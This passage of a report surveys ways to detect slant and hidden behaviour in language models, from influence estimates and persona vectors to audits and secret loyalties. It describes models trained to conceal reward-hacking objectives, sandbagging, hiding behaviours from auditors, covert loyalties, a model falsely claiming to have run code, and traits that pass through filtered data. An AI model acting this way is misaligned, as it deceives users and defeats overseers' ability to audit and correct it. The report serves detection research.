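Brazilek's rankings come from influence estimates, which try to work out what a model would have said had it never trained on a given document. Retraining a large model once for every document is impossible, so the estimate uses gradients. A text's gradient describes how each weight would have to change to alter the penalty on that text. The standard formula is

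influence = g(query)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(document),

where the query is the answer under investigation, each g is a gradient, and H corrects for how sharply the penalty curves as the weights change. If both gradients call for similar changes, training on the document made the answer more likely. H is far too large to compute for a language model, so every practical method approximates it.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether influence estimates find the right text. They trained small models with and without the sentences that showed a grammatical pattern or mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For the questions that only the fully trained model got right, they looked at the ten sentences with the highest estimated influence. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of those sentences were missing from the other model's training data.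 For facts, the highest share was 35%, and for models trained on Wikipedia it was 26%. With one of the methods, two thirds of the top sentences for facts mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris but not France.

On average, the estimates point towards relevant text, but a developer who deleted the top ten documents behind a false claim might remove few documents that state the claim. The largest model had trained on only 5.6 billion tokens, so results for commercial models could be better or worse.

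A slant from selection is even harder to detect because it is a property of a group of documents. In the toy corpus of 10,000 evenly split documents and 2,500 skewed ones, the favoured side has 60%. Removing one skewed document lowers that share by about 0.003 percentage points, which no one would notice. Adding up all 2,500 single effects gives 8 points, but removing the documents together lowers the share by 10. According to theoretical work cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, estimates for single documents can miss the effects of groups.

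*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) also warns that someone could pick the kind of estimate that supports the claim they want to make. Findings differ somewhat on what sort of text matters most. Brazilek's most influential edits contained concrete, dated commitments, while *Assert, don't describe* (2026) found that moral and evaluative wording shifted a model's reasoning about animals more than concrete description did. Both may be right, since Brazilek measured the prediction of text and *Assert, don't describe* measured the model's behaviour.

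### Predicting what a dataset will teach

Persona vectors can give an earlier warning than influence estimates, which usually start from an answer that someone has already noticed. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as flattery. One can find it by averaging the activity over answers that show the trait and subtracting the average over answers that don't. A team led by a different Chen introduced persona vectors in 2025, and Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Concept Influence* how to use them to screen training data.

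To score a training example, the developer compares the answer in the dataset with the answer the model would have given anyway:

score = v · (activity on the dataset's answer − activity on the model's own answer),

where v is the persona vector. Suppose the dataset's answer to a question measures 0.5 along the flattery direction. If the model's own answer measures 0.2, the example pushes it towards flattery by 0.3. If its own answer already measures 0.5, the example should teach it little. Averaging the scores over a dataset predicts which way training will move the model. Graham's five-example preview also tried to predict this, but from the model's written answers, which barely showed the spread of the right-leaning slant.

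Kowal and colleagues tested the method on fine-tuning sets in which half the examples were bad, such as harmful medical advice. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the unwanted trait in every setting. Their own method, which combines such vectors with influence estimates, worked best. But the simpler score often did about as well as ordinary influence estimates, and it took 142 seconds to score 1,000 examples instead of 1,161. At that rate, a fine-tuning set of 50,000 would take about two hours instead of sixteen.

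However, the developer has to choose the trait in advance and needs access to the model's internals. A vector for cruelty won't reveal a slant on taxes, and Kowal's experiments covered malice and flattery, not politics. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), these vectors form early in pretraining and still work after post-training, so a developer might not need a finished model to find them.

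Bhalla and colleagues' main method doesn't require anyone to name the trait first. It applies the kind of test described at the start of this section to thousands of concepts at once. They worked with features of a model's activity, as Wang and colleagues did, and grouped those that tend to occur together into concepts. For each pair of answers in a preference dataset, they recorded whether a concept appeared more in the chosen answer or in the rejected one. They also sorted the pairs by subject. The signal for a concept within a subject is

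Δ = average (chosen − rejected) within the subject − average (chosen − rejected) elsewhere.

If arguments for lower taxes score +0.20 on average in pairs about the economy and +0.05 elsewhere, Δ is 0.15. The researchers kept only signals that had the same direction in both halves of the data.

They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's preference pairs and compared its answers before and after. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much the concepts changed (R² = 0.9). A second version of the method, which searches for concepts tied to particular kinds of prompt, reached an R² of only 0.58, partly because some kinds made up about 0.1% of the data. Besides the fan fiction, the method found pairs that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, flattery of users with physics theories, and web links that were almost always invented. On standard safety tests, the trained model did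 resist harmful requests less than before.

This is probably the most promising of the screens for preference data, because it can find a problem nobody had thought of. It has two weaknesses for detecting political slant. The researchers used the same features to make the predictions and to check them, so a change that the features don't represent would be missing from both. And because Δ subtracts the average elsewhere, a lean that ran evenly through every subject would cancel out, so a developer worried about politics should also look at the raw averages.

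### Traits that the text never mentions

All these methods assume that the data contains some sign of what it will teach. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, found that a model's output can pass on a trait without containing any sign of it that a reader would recognise, which they call subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After removing everything but numbers and punctuation, they fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same model on the sequences. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

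It also worked with misalignment, a more worrying trait. A teacher that had become misaligned from training on insecure code wrote numbers, and the researchers removed 34 with bad associations, such as 666. The student trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as the controls. Training on filtered solutions to school mathematics problems had a similar effect.

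The trait passed only between models with the same starting weights, or closely matched ones. To explain this, Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student imitates a teacher that has moved a small step from their shared starting point, the student moves in a similar direction, whatever text it imitates. When they put the number sequences in a model's prompt instead of training on them, the preference didn't appear. A judge model that only reads such data would therefore have little evidence of the trait.

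Subliminal learning may be fragile, though. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated Cloud and colleagues' experiment with open models. The effect appeared only with some settings of LoRA, which trains only added weights, and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also weakened or disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing. The paper's title slightly overstates its evidence, because Cloud's most reliable results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods aren't public. Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues call traits such as a favourite animal simplistic and say that more complex ones need further research.

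Draganov and colleagues found in 2026 that a political slant could survive every data filter they tested. Cloud and colleagues recommend that safety checks also cover where a model and its training data came from, which a developer can record even when the text looks harmless.

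## Detecting skew in the trained model

If a slant gets past every check on the training data, testers can still look for it in the finished model. The simplest test is to turn off web search, ask the model and a clean control (or the version from before the suspect training) the same questions, and compare their lean scores. The questions should cover many topics and several languages, because a slant can spread to other subjects and be stronger in one language than another.

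### Telling a small shift from noise

A shift as large as the ones Chen and colleagues produced shows up in a few dozen answers, but a small one takes far more. When models A and B answer the same N questions, the standard error of the shift between them is

SE = √((Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)) / N),

where Var is the variance of a model's scores, and Cov, the covariance, measures how closely the two models' scores rise and fall together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) both recommend comparing models question by question, which takes advantage of the last term. If a question draws left-leaning answers from almost any model, that tendency cancels out.

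Suppose a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a real shift and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of questions needed is then about

N = 7.84 × (Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)) / shift².

The table assumes scores from −1 to +1, a standard deviation of 0.7 for each model, and a correlation of 0.8 between the two models' scores on the same question.

| True shift | Questions needed, comparing only the averages | Questions needed, comparing question by question |
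|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 190 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 770 | 150 |
| 0.05 | 3,070 | 610 |
| 0.02 | 19,200 | 3,840 |

Paraphrases of one question aren't independent, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats them as a single unit. It also includes a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model, so any shift it finds must come from noise or a scoring fault. A test with too few questions will also find no shift, so to conclude that a model has not shifted, the tester has to decide in advance how small a shift would count as none.

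Testing many topics creates false alarms. A hundred topics in five languages make 500 comparisons, and with a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, about 25 would look like shifts even if nothing had changed. The tester can lower that risk to 1 in 10,000 per comparison, but then needs nearly three times as many questions on each topic. When *evalci* (2026) corrected a public ranking of models for multiple comparisons, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

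### Unasked questions and missing baselines

A tester who chooses the topics to ask about can find shifts only on those topics. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that this limit applies to their own work. One of their training sets was 50 pieces of sales advice and marketing copy for food supplements, with research behind every claim. After training on it, GPT-4.1 endorsed a delusional user's decision to stop taking antipsychotic drugs. When asked to speculate about race and intelligence, it produced a theory about "lower-IQ groups". A company fine-tuning a model to sell supplements would have little reason to ask about either topic.

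The choice of questionnaire matters too. On OpinionsQA, which is based on American opinion surveys, right-leaning training moved the model's partisan score only from 0.05 to 0.01, and left-leaning training only from 0.05 to 0.07. A tester who saw only these results might well have dismissed the changes as too small to matter.

An outsider usually has no control model to compare against. If a model's lean score on taxes is −0.3, it may never have been skewed, or someone may have pushed it left from 0 or right from −0.6. Comparing it with rival models shows whether the score is unusual, but the rivals learned from much of the same web and may share its lean. The middle of the scale isn't a reliable baseline either, since the unaltered GPT-4.1 was already left of it.

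An outsider can get around this by using the model as its own control, as Waight and colleagues did when they asked about the same government in two languages. This comparison reveals a slant only if the slant differs between languages.

### Reading the difference between two models

Researchers who have the weights of both versions can compare the models' internal activity, which may show them what to ask about. Each layer of a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, fed 10,000 random web texts to a model and to its fine-tuned version. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated

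δ = average over all texts of (fine-tuned activation − original activation)

at the middle layer.

Suppose a model's activations consist of only two numbers, and fine-tuning changes them from (1.0, 0.2) to (1.1, 0.7) on one text and from (0.3, 0.9) to (0.2, 1.4) on another. The differences are (0.1, 0.5) and (−0.1, 0.5), and their average is (0, 0.5). Averaging cancels the part that depended on the text and leaves the constant shift that fine-tuning adds even to text on unrelated subjects.

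The researchers turned this list of numbers into words in two ways. First, they inserted the list into the model while the model processed a prompt that makes it repeat a word, and looked at which words came out. Second, they added a multiple of the list to the model's activations while the model answered ordinary requests. When they did this to a model trained on risky financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks.

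They tried the method on 33 models, most of them trained on false facts or bad advice. An investigating agent built on GPT-5 received the readings and could put five prompts to both versions of a model. It identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that had no readings but could send 50 prompts. The agent with readings got most of the details right for only 30%. Those details matter for political skew, because a tester who learns only that a model was trained on something about taxes knows what to ask it about, but not which side the training favoured.

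The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its training loss by favouring cakes whatever text it is processing. When the researchers removed this constant bias, all three models they tested got worse at predicting the training documents, and two of them got better at predicting random web text.

This also explains why ordinary data weakens the traces. A constant push towards cakes raises the penalty on text about anything else, so training no longer rewards the push once such text is mixed in. Adding even one ordinary text for every ten training documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent's average grade was above 2 out of 5, roughly the grade for naming only the subject. Mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well, most noticeably in a small Llama model.

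Minder and colleagues found few or no traces after ordinary chat training, which uses varied data. A slant from planted web text, diluted by trillions of other tokens, would presumably leave even less of a trace. Graham's left-leaning copy of GPT-4.1 showed that a slant can remain even when the data is diluted, but outsiders can't check that copy for traces because GPT-4.1's weights aren't public.

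### Comparing models from different companies

Subtraction works only when the two models have the same structure. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared unrelated models by training a program to describe the activity of both with a single dictionary of features. They reserved a separate part of the dictionary for each model and used the rest for both.

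When comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, the program found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama, without being given a list of political questions. Adjusting the Qwen feature switched censorship and pro-government answers on sensitive Chinese topics on and off. Strengthening the Llama feature made the model assert American superiority, but weakening it had no clear effect.

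An older version of the program, without reserved sections, found only one broad pro-China feature. On artificial data, where the researchers knew the right answers, the new version found more of the real differences but usually raised more false alarms. That tradeoff is reasonable for a tester who doesn't know what to look for, since checking a false lead takes only some extra questions. An outsider still lacks an unskewed baseline, because Qwen and Llama each have a national slant relative to the other.

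### Audits for hidden behaviour

In the cases discussed so far, the model has not been trained to hide anything. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its answers were scored, and to conceal that objective. Teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. In another such exercise, testers who could only talk to the models failed to identify the ones that underperformed on purpose.

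People can't repeat an audit once they know the hidden behaviour, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They built 56 models for it to examine, each a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions or scepticism about specific AI laws. For each behaviour, they used two kinds of training data (example conversations, or documents that describe the behaviour) and two methods of training the model not to disclose it.

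The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and gave ten guesses at the end of each attempt. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the investigator could use | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a tool that made the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and a tool that made the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
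| Chat, and a tool that supplied the first words of many of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, and a tool that pushed the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The most successful tools used a second language model to write large batches of varied prompts. Tools that examined the model's internals did worse overall but helped in some cases. With chat alone, the investigator found one document-trained model's scepticism about AI laws in only 1 of 16 attempts. A list of the model's active features raised that to 8, and the raw-text tool raised it to 15. The honesty tool did harm because it often produced reports of faults the models didn't have, which misled the investigator.

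How a model learned its behaviour mattered about as much as the tools. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% for models trained on example conversations and given the stronger training. Partisan fine-tuning like Chen's also uses example answers, so it may be closer to the second, harder case, although Chen's models never learned to hide anything. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports success rates of about 83% to 91% with a better honesty tool, but only on the document-trained models.

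These rates probably make auditing look easier than it is. Ten guesses are generous, and every model in the benchmark had something to find. An auditor of a commercial model doesn't know whether it has a hidden slant, and the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would report a slant in a model that has none. But the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger one might do better.

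A tester who already suspects a particular behaviour can use a newer method. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, briefly trained models on blatant examples of a behaviour while allowing only a small, random share of the weights to change. If a model already has the behaviour, a small change should be enough to bring it out. They measured

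R = score after training a small share of the weights / score after training all of them.

Qwen3.6 35B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. With 5% of the weights in training, R was 0.64 for that behaviour. R was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an earlier large search had found in the model.

The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the unaltered Qwen3 14B. The tester doesn't need to know what triggers the behaviour, and the examples only have to be related to the behaviour. For the model that was sceptical of AI laws, the examples were answers that dismissed internal safety checks and argued for releasing powerful models quickly. However, Kane and colleagues chose AuditBench models whose behaviour was already fairly clear, and they haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

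### Slants that seldom appear

A slant that affects only certain subjects is harder to find because most test questions are about something else. If it affects a share *q* of the questions a tester might ask, the chance that *n* random questions all miss it is (1 − *q*)^*n*. For a subject that comes up in one question in 1,000, a test of 500 questions misses it 61% of the time. The tester would need about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of asking at least one on that subject, and a single slanted answer among 3,000 would look like ordinary variation. The slant also barely changes the average score, since a shift of 0.8 on one topic in 100 moves the average by only 0.008.

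Skew that appears only after a trigger is harder to detect, because a random question almost never contains the right phrase or situation. One group of AuditBench models gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this through chat, and none of the tools that examined the model's internals helped. But when the investigator made the models write users' messages, they wrote as users who worked at Anthropic, like those in their training data. This exposed the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one of the two models with weaker training against confession, and in 14 of 16 on the other.

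### Who can check what

| Check | Developer | Regulator | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same questions in several languages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compare copies saved before and after each training stage | Yes | If the developer hands them over | Only if the developer publishes them |
| Read activation differences | Yes | With the weights of both versions | Only for open models with a public earlier version |
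| Measure how easily the model learns a suspected slant | Yes | With the weights | For open models, or through a suitable fine-tuning service |
| Search the training data | Yes | If the developer hands it over | Only for open corpora |
| Retrain without the suspect data | Yes, at great cost for pretraining | Rarely | Only on small models |

The developer can run every test, but it is also best placed to skew the model and may not want to look for skew. A regulator could do nearly as much if the law let it demand the weights, the earlier saved copies and the post-training data. The final weights alone would be much less useful, because the regulator would have no earlier version to subtract from them.

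Users can examine only the model's answers. A small team can collect thousands of them, as Convovo did before the midterms, but hidden instructions may affect the answers, and the company can change the model between tests. Users' checks are still of some use in detecting crude slants, since users were the first to notice Grok's strange replies about South Africa.

### Secret loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) concerns models with secret loyalties. A model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately made it advance the interests of a particular actor, such as a government or a company executive, without telling its users or auditors. A general lean to the left or right doesn't count. "Loyalty" here refers only to the model's behaviour.

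In *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of their paper, Kwon and colleagues argue that covert influence over AI models is a serious threat. Military staff now use these models on classified networks, and the models also write production code and increasingly help to develop their own successors, so covert influence over them would be valuable to many people. Experiments have already shown several components of the threat separately, including hidden behaviour that survives safety training and traits that pass through filtered data. The summary also cites Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions, which xAI called unintended, to illustrate what undisclosed favouritism could look like.

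In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that auditors who questioned the model missed its narrow loyalty unless they knew whom it served, and even then detection rates stayed low. Checking the training data did reveal the loyalty.

Kwon and colleagues think the threat can be addressed because a loyalty has a beneficiary, which gives testers something definite to look for. A tester can describe the same scandal or border dispute several times with different names and see whether the model gives one name special treatment. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that there are about 25 high-priority beneficiaries, or 500 to 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to a leading company's training systems. At 100 questions per name, a list of 2,000 needs 200,000 questions, which software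 can easily ask. But if each name has a 5% risk of a false alarm, about 100 of 2,000 innocent names would look suspicious.

The essay also suggests having models from different companies check each other's work, since one actor is unlikely to have corrupted all of them. This could expose a loyalty planted at a single company. It would do much less against state media on the open web, which every developer's crawlers can collect. According to the essay, it is also more likely than not that one company will pull well ahead of the others, which would leave no comparable models to check its own.

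There are some reasons to doubt how serious the threat is. *AI Integrity* (2026) judged in June that current models lacked the awareness and agency to scheme for someone over a long period, though it expected that they might gain these abilities soon. It also doubts that planted pretraining text could instil such a sophisticated loyalty, because the method is too indirect. The loyalty might also spread to related views, much as Graham's economics answers affected views on criminal justice, and so become easier to notice. For example, a model trained to favour one dictator might start praising authoritarian governments in general. The LessWrong essay raises this objection but finds little support for it, because the loyalties in the experiments it cites stayed narrow. Further training might also gradually remove a loyalty before anyone could use it.

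Kwon and colleagues also list several reasons to doubt that the threat is as addressable as their paper's title suggests. Reading the training data isn't enough, because traits can pass through harmless-looking text. Models can sometimes detect a test and behave differently. When examining a model's internals, it may be hard to distinguish loyalty to a politician from ordinary knowledge about that politician.

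Their recommendations therefore go beyond testing. They want developers to restrict access to the training process, even for executives, and governments to buy AI from several suppliers. They also want governments to get testing tools from someone other than the company under test, because an insider who can alter a model's training may also be able to alter the software that monitors it.
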